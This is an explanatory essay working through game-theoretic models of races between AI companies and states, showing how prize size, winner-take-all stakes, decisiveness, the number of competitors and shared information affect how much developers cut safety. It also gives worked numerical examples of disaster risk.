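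However, a larger prize can also shorten testing by making the rival faster. In the earlier example with running costs, doubling the prize raised each firm's monthly chance of success from 3 to 6 percent. A researcher whose rival sped up that much would stop waiting, because a 5 percent improvement is no longer worth a 6 percent risk of losing everything. A company whose rivals are already working as fast as they can would have no such reason to hurry.

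Hopenhayn and Squintani found a similar problem with patents. Fear of being beaten to a patent can lead firms to file too early and cut their research short, whereas economists had mostly worried that firms would keep inventions secret for too long. *Researcher's Dilemma* suggests that the more efficient researcher always lets ideas mature for longer than a less efficient rival does. *Competition and Quality in Science* examines how such races affect the quality of real research.

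These models include only quality that the researcher gets credit for, which leaves out tests that mainly protect other people.

### A contest for AGI

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, applied contest theory directly to AGI. In their model, a team that invests x while its rival invests y succeeds with probability:

**a × x / (b + x + y)**

Here a is the highest chance of success that the team's technology allows, and b measures how hard the research is. Because of b, a team can fail even without a rival, and nobody may build AGI. Each team tries to maximize its chance of winning, as long as it doesn't lose money on average. That may accurately describe founders who care more about being first than about profit.

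Only the strongest team enters, unless several are tied. Suppose the prize is 100, b is 8 for both teams, and a is 0.5 for the stronger team and 0.4 for the weaker one. The weaker team can break even only if total investment is 32 or less, and the stronger team only if it is 42 or less. The stronger team therefore invests 42, and the weaker team stays out. The stronger team then has a 42 percent chance of building AGI, so on average it wins back what it spent.

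If the stronger team wants profit instead, it invests less, which leaves room for the weaker team to compete. In the example, the stronger team invests 8 and the weaker team invests 24. The weaker team is now more likely to win, with a 24 percent chance against the stronger team's 10 percent. A leader with a commercial motive could therefore make the race more crowded.

If the stronger team is trying to maximize its chance of winning, doubling the prize to 200 raises its investment from 42 to 92. Its chance of success rises only from 42 to 46 percent, because its technology limits that chance to 50 percent no matter how much it invests.

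Naudé and Dimitri add an intermediate prize for a team that builds something valuable but falls short of AGI. If this prize is worth 50 and the stronger team has up to a 50 percent chance of getting it, the team's investment rises from 42 to 67 and its chance of building AGI rises from 42 to about 45 percent. In the Tullock contest above, a payment to the losers reduced effort because they received it however little they had spent. An intermediate prize increases effort because a team has to invest to win it. The businesses that AI companies have built with today's models look more like intermediate prizes than payments to losers.

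The 2018 paper recommends that governments offer intermediate prizes, partly because more investment would improve the quality of the eventual AGI. But the model has no variable for safety, so all the extra investment could go into capability. The abstract of the journal version, *The race for an artificial general intelligence* (2019), omits the claim about quality. It mentions only the higher probability of finding AGI and concludes that public control becomes more urgent.

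Another proposal in the 2018 paper is a tax on the winner that rises with how unfriendly its AGI is. A tax works like a smaller prize. In the example, a 50 percent tax would cut the stronger team's investment from 42 to 17 and its chance of success from 42 to 34 percent, and a tax of 84 percent or more would stop it from investing at all. If teams could make their AGI friendlier, the tax could also give them a reason to do so, but the model doesn't include that choice. The government would need to measure how friendly an AGI is and still be able to collect the tax after a team has built one.

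Naudé and Dimitri expected the number of serious competitors to stay at about half a dozen. That was a reasonable forecast, though in the basic model only one team enters unless teams are tied. Several companies are still spending heavily, which suggests that they are closely matched, that some want profit, or that they disagree about who is strongest.

### What the older theories leave out

Patent races usually end with one invention, and the patent stops others from selling it. AI companies release one model after another, copy each other's methods, and can keep good businesses after losing the lead. Patent-race theory fits AI best if the industry's leaders are right that one breakthrough will decide the race.

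The theories' more serious omission is the possibility of disaster. In an ordinary contest, a gamble can deprive a rival of victory, but someone still wins the prize. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing is worth 80, and a company is certain to come second if it plays safe. A shortcut would give it an even chance of coming first. If the shortcut carries no risk of disaster, the company's expected payoff rises from 80 to 90 and its rival's falls from 100 to 90, so the total stays at 180.

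Now suppose the shortcut also has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster that leaves both companies with nothing. The company's expected payoff from taking it falls to 76.5, so it does better to accept second place. Its caution also saves its rival from an expected loss of 23.5, although the company doesn't consider this when it decides. If second place were worth nothing, however, the company would take the shortcut, because doing so would raise its expected payoff from 0 to 42.5.

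## Does a bigger prize by itself make a developer less careful?

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues modeled a race in which cutting corners can cause a disaster. Teams in the model are no less careful when the prize is $1 trillion than when it is $1 billion, provided that the winner's and losers' payoffs grow in the same proportion. This result depends on assumptions about what teams give up to be safe and what a disaster would destroy, and neither assumption fully holds for real companies.

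### A race in which safety costs speed

Several teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each has a capability c, which reflects its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Adding 0.1 of safety lowers a team's score as much as losing 0.1 of capability.

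The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works safely, so a level of 0.6 leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a safe AI, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the winner–loser gap. A team with e = 0 doesn't care which team builds a safe AI, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

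Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader's capability is greater than the second team's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, because it would be sure to win but might cause a disaster. Staying behind would give it (1 − e)s. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake if:

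**s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s**

This simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

For example, suppose the leader's capability is 0.9, the second team's is 0.6, and e is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.5. Winning would be worth about 0.5 to that team and staying behind 0.4, so it would overtake. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the second team would have to cut its safety to just under 0.3 to win. Staying behind would be worth 0.3, so it would gain nothing by overtaking.

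With the same lead of 0.3, the leader can be completely safe or very dangerous, depending on how much the second team minds losing:

| Winner–loser gap (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

### Why the size of the prize cancels out

If every payoff in the model were 1,000 times larger, the second team would compare 1,000(s − Δ) with 1,000(1 − e)s. The factor of 1,000 cancels, so the leader's safety is still Δ/e.

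In the example with e = 0.5, suppose winning safely is worth $1 billion. When the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second team can expect about $300 million whether it overtakes or stays behind. If winning safely is worth $1 trillion, the second team can expect about $300 billion either way. Its potential gain from winning and its potential loss from a disaster are both 1,000 times larger.

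*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model to firms that promise to give away part of their winnings. It too finds that multiplying the winner's and losers' payoffs by the same factor leaves behavior unchanged.

The size of the prize cancels out under other rules for winning too. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 post on the forum LessWrong, considers two teams that divide their resources between safety and speed. Extra speed improves a team's chance of winning gradually, so the faster team doesn't always win. A team should move resources from safety to speed only if:

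**(relative fall in its chance of a safe result) / (relative rise in its chance of winning) < relative loss if the rival wins**

Suppose skipping a test would raise a team's chance of winning by 1 percent of its current value and lower its chance of a safe result by 0.3 percent. The ratio of the second change to the first is 0.3, so the team should skip the test only if the rival's victory would be worth at least 30 percent less to it than its own. These quantities are all proportions, so the size of the prize doesn't affect the answer.

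How careful the rival is also matters, because a victory that probably ends in disaster is worth little to anyone. Suppose a rival's safe success is worth 90 percent as much to a team as its own, and the rival is 20 percent more likely to avoid disaster. A win by the rival is then worth 1.08 times as much to the team as its own win (0.9 × 1.2), so the team should prefer the rival to win and has no reason to speed up.

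A prize that grows only for the winner can make a leader less careful, because it raises e, the gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs as a share of the winner's. Suppose the winner's payoff rises from 1 to 10 while a loser still gets 0.5. Then e rises from 0.5 to 0.95, and a leader with a lead of 0.3 cuts its safety from 0.6 to about 0.32. If the loser's payoff had also grown tenfold, to 5, the leader would have kept its safety at 0.6.

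### When money can buy safety

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, safety work hurts a team only by setting it back in the race. If safety work instead costs money but takes no extra time, a bigger prize can make a company more careful.

A hypothetical example, which is an illustration and not a published result, shows how. A company has an even chance of winning a prize V, whatever it spends on safety, and gets nothing if it loses. If it spends m billion dollars on safety, the chance of avoiding disaster is m/(m + 1). With V also in billions, its expected profit is:

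**(V/2) × m/(m + 1) − m**

Spending more is worthwhile as long as each extra dollar adds more than $1 to the expected winnings. An extra dollar adds (V/2)/(m + 1)² dollars, which falls to $1 when m = √(V/2) − 1, so the company should stop there.

| Prize | Safety spending | Spending as a share of the prize | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 billion | $1 billion | 12.5% | 50% |
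| $200 billion | $9 billion | 4.5% | 90% |
| $20 trillion | $99 billion | 0.5% | 99% |

The company becomes much more careful as the prize grows, although it spends a smaller share of the prize on safety. A smaller share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the company cares less about safety.

The company still spends less on safety than would be best for the industry. Suppose all the danger comes from its AI, and a rival wins the prize if the company doesn't. The two companies together would do best if the company spent √V − 1, which is about $13 billion when the prize, V, is $200 billion. It spends only $9 billion because it ignores the benefit to its rival.

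The example assumes that safety spending has no effect on the company's chance of winning. If every extra dollar spent on safety could have gone into speed instead, the company would face the same trade-off as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Companies may also respond to better safety by going faster. In Gan's calibration, racing companies put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research and face a 75 percent chance of disaster. If each month of safety research taught them a quarter more, the risk would fall to 63 percent at the same pace. But the companies would raise the share for capability research to 61 percent, and the risk would fall only to 66 percent. The faster pace would undo about a quarter of the improvement.

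Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe depends on how many firms are competing. With few firms, extra resources can improve safety because each firm has room to pursue both safety and speed. Above a critical number of firms, the effect reverses. A bigger prize that attracts more investment could therefore make an industry of two or three companies safer and a more crowded one more dangerous.

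### When a disaster would destroy more than the prize

A company's existing business gives it another reason to avoid disaster, but one that matters less as the prize grows.

In another hypothetical illustration, a company has an existing business worth B, which it keeps unless there is a disaster, and competes for an additional prize V. The chance of avoiding disaster is its safety level s, and its chance of winning is 1 − s, so a completely safe company is certain to lose. Its expected payoff is:

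**s × [(1 − s)V + B]**

The company does best by choosing s = (1 + B/V)/2, or 1 if this is greater than 1. With an existing business worth $100 billion, it would choose:

| Prize | Safety | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1 | 0% |
| $500 billion | 0.6 | 40% |
| $10 trillion | 0.505 | 49.5% |

When the prize is worth no more than the business, the company doesn't race. As the prize grows beyond that, the company takes more risk, but its safety never falls below 0.5. A company with no existing business would choose a safety level of 0.5 for a prize of any size, because the value of the prize (V) cancels out when the value of the business (B) is zero. A bigger prize therefore makes an established company behave more like a startup with nothing else to lose.

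Gan's calibration shows a similar pattern with three companies. When the prize is worth the same as each company's existing business, the companies put about 8 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of disaster is 49 percent. When the prize is three times as large, they put in 50 percent, and the chance of disaster rises to 75 percent. At nine times, they put in 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the chance of disaster is 81 percent. If the existing businesses grew in proportion to the prize, both the share of computing power and the chance of disaster would stay the same. The percentages depend on Gan's assumptions, including a 75 percent chance of disaster at full speed, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

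Anthropic is probably closer to the startup. It made an operating profit of about $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026. At 20 times a full year's profit at that rate, its business would be worth about $65 billion, but it went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The rest of that valuation comes from expected growth. Some of that growth would be ordinary sales that the company could keep even if a rival reached AGI first, so $65 billion is a low estimate of what it could lose besides the prize. Google had a very profitable business before the current race began, which should give it more reason to be careful.

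A disaster could also kill people, including a company's leaders. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who would rather lose than suffer a disaster. A player gets 0 for losing safely, −1 for a disaster and V for winning, so V is the value of winning relative to the harm a disaster does to a player who would otherwise have lost safely. Each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make it stronger but more dangerous, and the danger depends on the least careful player, whether or not that player wins.

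In Polborn's numerical example, the danger rises steadily as players loosen their restrictions. If there are two players and each one's chance of winning is proportional to the strength of its technology, the formula for the chance of disaster in the safest equilibrium simplifies to:

**V / (3V + 4)**

When the prize is worth a tenth as much as the harm from a disaster, the risk is about 2 percent. It rises to 14 percent when the two are equal, and to 29 percent when the prize is worth ten times as much. The risk stays below one third however large the prize becomes. Most of the increase comes while the prize is still comparable in value to the other things a disaster would destroy.

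Polborn compares AI with the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought that even a Nazi victory was better than any chance of ending humanity. He later decided to go ahead if the risk was below about three in a million. Victory was an enormous prize, but he would accept only a tiny risk for it because a disaster would have destroyed so much more.

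As the prize grows, it quickly outweighs what shareholders could lose in a disaster, but it may not outweigh the value a founder places on their own life. How a company responds to a bigger prize therefore depends on who controls it.

### When a bigger prize attracts more companies

A bigger prize can also make the race more dangerous by attracting new competitors, even if it doesn't change how existing companies think. In a Tullock contest, where a player's chance of winning is its share of total spending, each of n identical players expects a profit of V/n² from a prize worth V. If joining costs a fixed amount F, companies will keep joining until one more could not expect to recover that cost, so the contest can support at most √(V/F) companies, rounded down. With an entry cost of $1 billion, a $9 billion prize can support three companies and a $100 billion prize can support ten.

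However, a larger prize attracts no new developers if the cost of entry rises as fast as the prize. This may be happening in AI, where companies now commit hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power. In Naudé and Dimitri's contest, a bigger prize doesn't attract weaker teams either, because the strongest team invests so much that the weaker ones can't break even.

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the average risk when each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, differences in capability matter more, and a team gains less from cutting safety. If teams know one another's capabilities, the average gap between the best two is µ/(n + 1). Adding teams therefore tends to bring the second team closer to the leader, which forces the leader to take more risk. When µ is less than e, the average chance of disaster is:

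**1 − µ / (e(n + 1))**

More teams also increase the risk when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each team then chooses a safety level of µ/(en), capped at 1. Cutting safety a little improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the extra danger from its AI matters only if it wins, which is less likely with more teams, so each team has less reason to avoid that danger.

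Information makes the race more dangerous in the following example, which uses the paper's formulas with µ = 2 and e = 1:

| What each team knows | Average risk with 2 teams | Average risk with 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60.0% |
| Only its own capability | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Every team's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

Teams can become less careful when they know everyone's capability. A team that is slightly behind then knows exactly how much safety it must give up to win, and the leader has to lower its own safety to stay ahead. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether a small cut would make any difference.

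A commenter on *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* attributes the result partly to the rule that the highest score always wins. Under this rule, a tiny cut in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory. In practice, nobody can be sure who will win, and a company that comes second may still earn a lot. The commenter therefore thinks a little more information probably does no harm. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which presents a later model of military technology races, likewise finds that information has two opposing effects on risk.

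Adding teams can also reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability. Teams with low capability then take the most risk, and they are less likely to win in a larger field. If µ is 5 and e is 0.5, the average risk falls from 3.0 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. Adding teams reduces the risk only when capability affects who wins much more than cutting safety does, and in those cases the race is already fairly safe.

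Polborn finds another case where more competitors reduce the danger. When the prize is worth a tenth of the harm from a disaster, the chance of disaster falls from 2.3 percent with two players to 1.5 percent with five. A small improvement in one player's technology is less likely to decide a race with many players, but a disaster is just as bad for each of them. When the prize is worth ten times the harm, the risk instead rises from 29 percent with two players to 35 percent with four. Most of what each player could lose in a disaster is then its chance at the prize, and that chance shrinks as more players join.

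Polborn considers small prizes the normal case because a player who valued the prize more than the harm would accept a coin toss between winning and disaster over losing safely. Almost nobody would do that if the disaster meant death. This argument is convincing for people thinking about their own lives, but weaker for a company that acts for its shareholders, most of whom would accept a coin toss between a fortune and the loss of a small investment.

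In other recent models, more companies make the race more dangerous. In Gan's calibration, the chance of disaster is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. These figures assume that extra companies add danger only by making the race faster. If each new company also brings its own danger, companies may race less hard once there are more than three. The total risk still increases with each added company up to five, the largest number for which Gan calculates it.

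Polborn reached a similar conclusion with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda in 2026, using different assumptions. In their model, an industry has a fixed pool of resources, and when more firms share it, they spend more of it on speed and less on safety. In Polborn's earlier model, loosening restrictions makes the technology stronger at no direct cost. The newer assumption seems more realistic for AI companies, which must divide scarce chips and researchers between safety and capability.

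In the 2026 model, when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, but firms race for it anyway. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that firms would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

For example, suppose a company in the race to build AGI would have a 20 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100 if there is no disaster. The chance of disaster is 50 percent, and the company would lose 50 in one. If it joins the race, it can expect to win 10 and lose 25, for a net loss of 15. If it stays out and the danger is just as great without it, it can expect to lose 25. The company therefore joins, even though it would prefer that nobody built AGI.

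It also matters who the new competitors are, since one careless newcomer could do more harm than several careful ones. In Polborn's 2025 model, the player that values the prize most determines how dangerous the race becomes. The others match its safety level, because being more careful than the most reckless player reduces their chance of winning without making a disaster any less likely.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, several of which belonged to people who dismissed safety concerns. Probably few of these programs could afford to compete with the leading companies today. But a larger prize makes it easier for such a program to find investors, including some willing to overlook its attitude to safety.

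## What changes when the winner takes nearly everything?

A company that expects the winner to take nearly everything has reason to hurry because it would have little left if it lost (a large winner–loser gap). It has a second reason if it also believes that a short lead is enough to win (a highly decisive race).

A company can believe that the winner will get everything without believing that being faster helps it win, or the reverse. If a government drew lots for a monopoly, the winner would get everything, but speed wouldn't improve anyone's chances. In a 100-metre race, the fastest runner always wins, even if second prize is nearly as big as first. Companies have a strong reason to cut corners on safety only when a lead improves their chances of winning and losing would leave them much worse off than winning.

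### How the gap and decisiveness combine

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, vary the two separately. They keep Armstrong and colleagues' setup, in which a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, but the team with the higher score doesn't always win. With two teams, one team's chance of winning is:

**1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))**

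Here the lead is the team's score minus its rival's, exp is the exponential function, and m is decisiveness. If m is zero, each team is equally likely to win. As m grows, the model approaches Armstrong and colleagues' race, where the higher score always wins and the leader's safety is Δ/e.

Suppose two teams know that they are equally capable, and both choose a safety level s. If one of them gives up 0.01 of safety, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 × m/4. Winning instead of losing is worth e × s to it, where e is the winner–loser gap. The cut costs it 0.01 × ½, because the extra danger matters only if it wins, which happens half the time. The gain equals the cost when s is:

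**2 / (m × e)**

If this is greater than 1, both teams choose complete safety. The formula gives these results:

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Chance of disaster if e = 0.5 | Chance of disaster if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| 8 | 69% | 50% | 75% |
| 20 | 88% | 80% | 90% |

When m = 4 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is zero. Doubling either one raises it to 50 percent, and doubling both raises it to 75 percent.

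Someone who expects one company to capture the whole market will often expect a large gap between winning and losing, and a large advantage from being ahead. If the winner can shut its rivals out of the market, the losers' businesses shrink. If it can do so within a few months, a lead of a few months is enough to win. But if customers can easily switch to a better model that comes out later, a head start matters less and the runner-up keeps more of its business.

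Decisiveness also depends on how companies make progress. Emery and colleagues expect a more decisive race if companies can reach advanced AI by training known kinds of model with more computing power, because the company with the most will probably win. If nobody knows which methods will work, luck matters more.

### Why a company would turn down a month's delay

Gan combines the gap and decisiveness in a single condition for slowing down. Each of N companies chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research, and devoting a larger share gets a company to advanced AI sooner. As before, every company gets a business worth B and the winner also gets the prize, Π, unless there is a disaster, in which case no one gets anything.

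Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds of winning the prize against a given rival by exp(κ), so κ measures how decisive a lead is. Gan's main calibration sets κ at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A three-month lead over two level rivals would raise a company's chance of winning only from 33 percent to about 39 percent.

Suppose three companies are level and one of them considers a month's delay. The prize is worth three times as much as each company's business, so a company with a one-third chance of winning has an expected payoff of 2B. The delay has two costs:

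- The company gets its payoff a month later. At Gan's discount rate, r, this costs 0.25 percent of the payoff.
- Its chance of winning falls by about 1.7 percentage points. Since the prize is worth 3B, this costs about 0.05B, or 2.5 percent of its expected payoff.

The delay therefore has to improve the company's chance of avoiding disaster by at least 2.75 percent of its current value. But each company's AI causes only a third of the danger, so one company's delay brings only a third of the improvement that all three could achieve by delaying together. The company accepts the delay only if a month's delay by everyone would reduce the hazard by three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. In general, the condition is:

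**hazard saved if every company delays a month ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π**

The hazard here is the total accumulated over the whole development period, and a saving of 1 percent means subtracting 0.01 from it. The last symbol, π, is the prize's share of everything the companies could own between them, Π / (Π + NB), which is one half in this example.

If a common rule delayed every company by a month, no company's odds of winning would change, and each would benefit from the whole reduction in hazard. The companies would be better off under the rule if the delay reduced the hazard by more than 0.25 percent. A company acting alone would need a reduction of more than 8.25 percent, which is 33 times as large. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the difference, and the other 0.5 comes from the hazard externality, meaning the danger to others that each company ignores.

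Multiplying Π and B by the same factor doesn't change π, so the condition stays the same. If only the prize becomes 1,000 times larger, π rises to 0.999 and the required saving rises to about 15.7 percent. An even larger prize can't raise the required saving much further because π can't be greater than 1, but decisiveness has no such limit. Once the prize is much larger than the companies' other business, the belief that a short lead wins can therefore do more to speed up the race than further growth in the prize.

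### How much of the danger comes from competing for the prize?

Gan calculates what three companies would do in several versions of the race:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Months of development | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, main calibration | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Race half as decisive | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| Race twice as decisive | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
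| Each company counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Halving decisiveness has the same effect as shrinking the prize from three times the value of each company's business to one times that value, because both halve κπ.

Under the common rule, the companies almost stop capability research, spending only 0.06 percent of their computing power on it. AI still advances, because Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months. After 69 months a company has nearly 3,000 times as much, so 0.06 percent is more than its entire original supply. That assumption is generous, since investors might not pay for so many chips if companies had few new models to sell. If the rule could delay development by no more than a year, the companies would spend about 8 percent of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of disaster would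 be 47 percent.

The share of the danger that comes from competing for the prize depends on which cause Gan removes first. If speed first stops affecting who wins, the chance of disaster falls from 75 to 12 percent. Making companies count all the danger they add then lowers it to 6 percent. In this order, competition for the prize accounts for 91 percent of the difference between racing and a common rule.

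Gan can also start by making companies count all the danger they add, which cuts the chance of disaster from 75 to 33 percent. Removing the competition then cuts it to 6 percent, so in this order competition explains only 39 percent of the total drop. Its average share across the two calculations is 65 percent.

The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. A company that ignores two thirds of the danger needs a reduction in hazard three times as large to make up for any loss, including a loss of its chance at the prize. Removing either cause is enough to make the companies slow down a lot.

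All these figures describe an assumed scenario. Gan took the 75 percent risk and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research, and did not measure it from how AI customers behave. If the chance of disaster at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, competition for the prize explains 44 percent of the difference on average, and the hazard externality explains more than half.

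Companies that think AI is fairly safe might develop it fast even if speed didn't affect who won. If the chance of disaster at full speed were 10 percent, a month's delay by all three companies at their current pace would lower that chance by only 0.63 percentage points. Even if speed didn't affect who won, a company would need a reduction of 0.75 points to accept the delay. In surveys of AI researchers, median risk estimates are 5 to 10 percent, but these aren't for development at full speed, where the risk should be higher. Fast development is weak evidence that a company expects the winner to take everything, because its leaders may think the danger is small.

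The model also fixes the share of computing power that goes to safety research at 5 percent, so it can show how fast companies would develop AI but not how much computing power they would choose to devote to safety. Gan does calculate what would happen if every company had to raise that share to 25 percent. Racing companies would speed up, putting all their remaining computing power into capability research, and the chance of disaster would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance of disaster would fall to 4 percent.

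### When one company slows down

A company that slows down alone reduces the danger from its own AI, but its rivals may speed up or slow down in response. In Gan's model, they respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too only if:

**Π / B > N(N − 2)**

With two companies, the rival slows down whatever the size of the prize. With three, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times each company's business, and with five, only if it is worth more than 15 times.

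A more extreme winner-take-all market makes companies more likely to slow down when a rival drops out. Suppose one of three evenly matched companies drops out, raising each remaining company's chance of winning from one third to one half. An extra month's lead now adds about an eighth more to a company's chance of winning than it did before. If losers get nothing, the company's expected payoff has risen by half, so it has much more to lose in a disaster and slows down. If every company has a very valuable business that it will keep even if it loses the race, its expected payoff barely changes, and it speeds up because a lead now adds more to its chance of winning.

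In the main calibration, the prize is exactly the size at which rivals ignore a small slowdown, but they do respond to a large one. If one company cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent of its computing power, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of disaster then falls to 57 percent, but a common rule would reduce it by about four times as much.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, according to UChicago Harris, a firm that credibly promises to invest more in safety should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. The promise has to be credible because a firm that could secretly speed up again would gain by doing so.

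In Gan's model, companies would also slow down if they published all their capability research immediately. Each discovery would then help every company equally, so no company could get ahead. Each company's research would also bring every company's AI and its dangers closer, so a company would no longer consider only a third of the danger its research adds. Capability research would fall to 0.06 percent of computing power, the same as under a common rule.

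Publication is unlikely to work this well in practice. A company that waits three months before publishing still has a three-month lead, and it can keep its most valuable discoveries secret. Foreign rivals could also read the research without publishing their own. In the model, disaster means losing control of AI, which leaves out the danger that published research might help people misuse AI deliberately.

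### When more firms share the same resources

In Gan's model, each new company brings its own computing power. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, companies divide a fixed pool of resources and put more of it into speed as their number grows.

A simplified example, which is an illustration and not their published model, shows how this can happen. Several firms share the pool equally, and each divides its resources between speed and safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the total spent on speed. If it wins, the chance of disaster is the fraction of its resources that it spent on speed. The winner gets V, the losers get nothing, and a disaster costs every firm D. With n firms, the fraction that each spends on speed in equilibrium is:

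**(n − 1) / (2n − 1 + nD/V)**

With a prize of 100 and a disaster that costs each firm 50, the results are:

| Firms | Resources spent on speed, and chance of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.0 |
| 3 | 31% | 7.7 |
| 4 | 33% | 0 |
| 5 | 35% | −4.3 |

As in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a firm with more rivals is less likely to win, so it benefits less from its own safety work. But moving faster can still keep its rivals from winning.

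With five firms, each would prefer that nobody built AGI, but none quits. A firm that dropped out would still face the danger from the other four, and its expected payoff would fall from −4.3 to −16.7.

In the example, doubling the prize to 200 while keeping five firms raises the chance of disaster from 35 to 39 percent. But it also raises each firm's expected payoff from −4.3 to 4.9, and firms now break even when six compete, rather than four. A larger prize can thus make it worthwhile for firms to join a more dangerous race. People outside the industry face the extra danger without any chance of winning the prize.

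### When it helps to know how far ahead a rival is

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race can become more dangerous when teams know one another's capabilities. Emery and colleagues find that this depends on decisiveness (m), which is how strongly a lead affects a team's chance of winning. In one set of their simulations, with a winner–loser gap of 0.9, this knowledge made the race more dangerous only when m was above about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 gives a team about a 65 percent chance of winning.

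Teams that learn they are close rivals become less careful, while teams that learn they are far apart have less reason to cut safety, because a small cut is unlikely to change who wins. In a highly decisive race, close rivals cut safety so much that this knowledge does more harm than good. In a less decisive race, even close rivals gain little by cutting safety, and the benefit to teams that are far apart matters more.

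Revealing progress may therefore be risky if companies all believe that a short lead will be permanent. Openness about capabilities is more likely to calm the race if they expect customers to keep switching between suppliers. Companies as close together as today's leaders will often learn from each other's disclosures only that the race is close.

Emery and colleagues also consider danger from AI that loses the race. A laggard's system could still cause a disaster, and laggards tend to take more risks. Each team has less reason to be careful when part of the danger is outside its control. In the simplest case, the loser gets nothing and no team knows its own or its rival's capability. If half the danger then comes from the loser, a team chooses half as much safety, unless the race was so safe that it would have chosen complete safety anyway. This is another form of the hazard externality,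 and it makes a large gap between winner and loser more harmful.

The published version of *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* reports that more decisive races are "usually" more dangerous. One reason for the exceptions is that laggards, who take the most risk, win less often when the race is more decisive.

### When does it pay to pause?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race toward superintelligence or pause to make it as safe as possible. Winning safely is worth 1 and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − W, so the winner's advantage, W, is the winner–loser gap. Each state loses C in a disaster, and C can be greater than 1. The chance of disaster is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

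Racing gives a state an advantage over a rival that pauses. The size of this advantage depends on σ, the model's measure of uncertainty, and a smaller σ makes the race more decisive. If q is the rival's chance of winning when both states do the same thing, a state should pause alongside a rival that pauses if:

**C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1**

It should pause even though its rival is racing if:

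**C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1**

For two equally capable states, these formulas give the following thresholds:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Pause if the rival pauses and C is at least | Pause if the rival races and C is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

When the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1, both states race if the harm from a disaster is less than 1.6 times the value of winning, and both pause if it is more than 8.9 times that value. In between, each state prefers to do what it expects the other to do, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. If the winner's advantage is smaller or the race is less decisive, a pause becomes possible at a lower level of harm.

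A clear leader may pause while its rival races. Suppose the leader would have a 90 percent chance of winning if both states did the same thing, a disaster is twice as bad as winning is good, and W is 1. The leader then does better by pausing, whatever its rival does. But if the leader pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent, so the laggard takes the risk.

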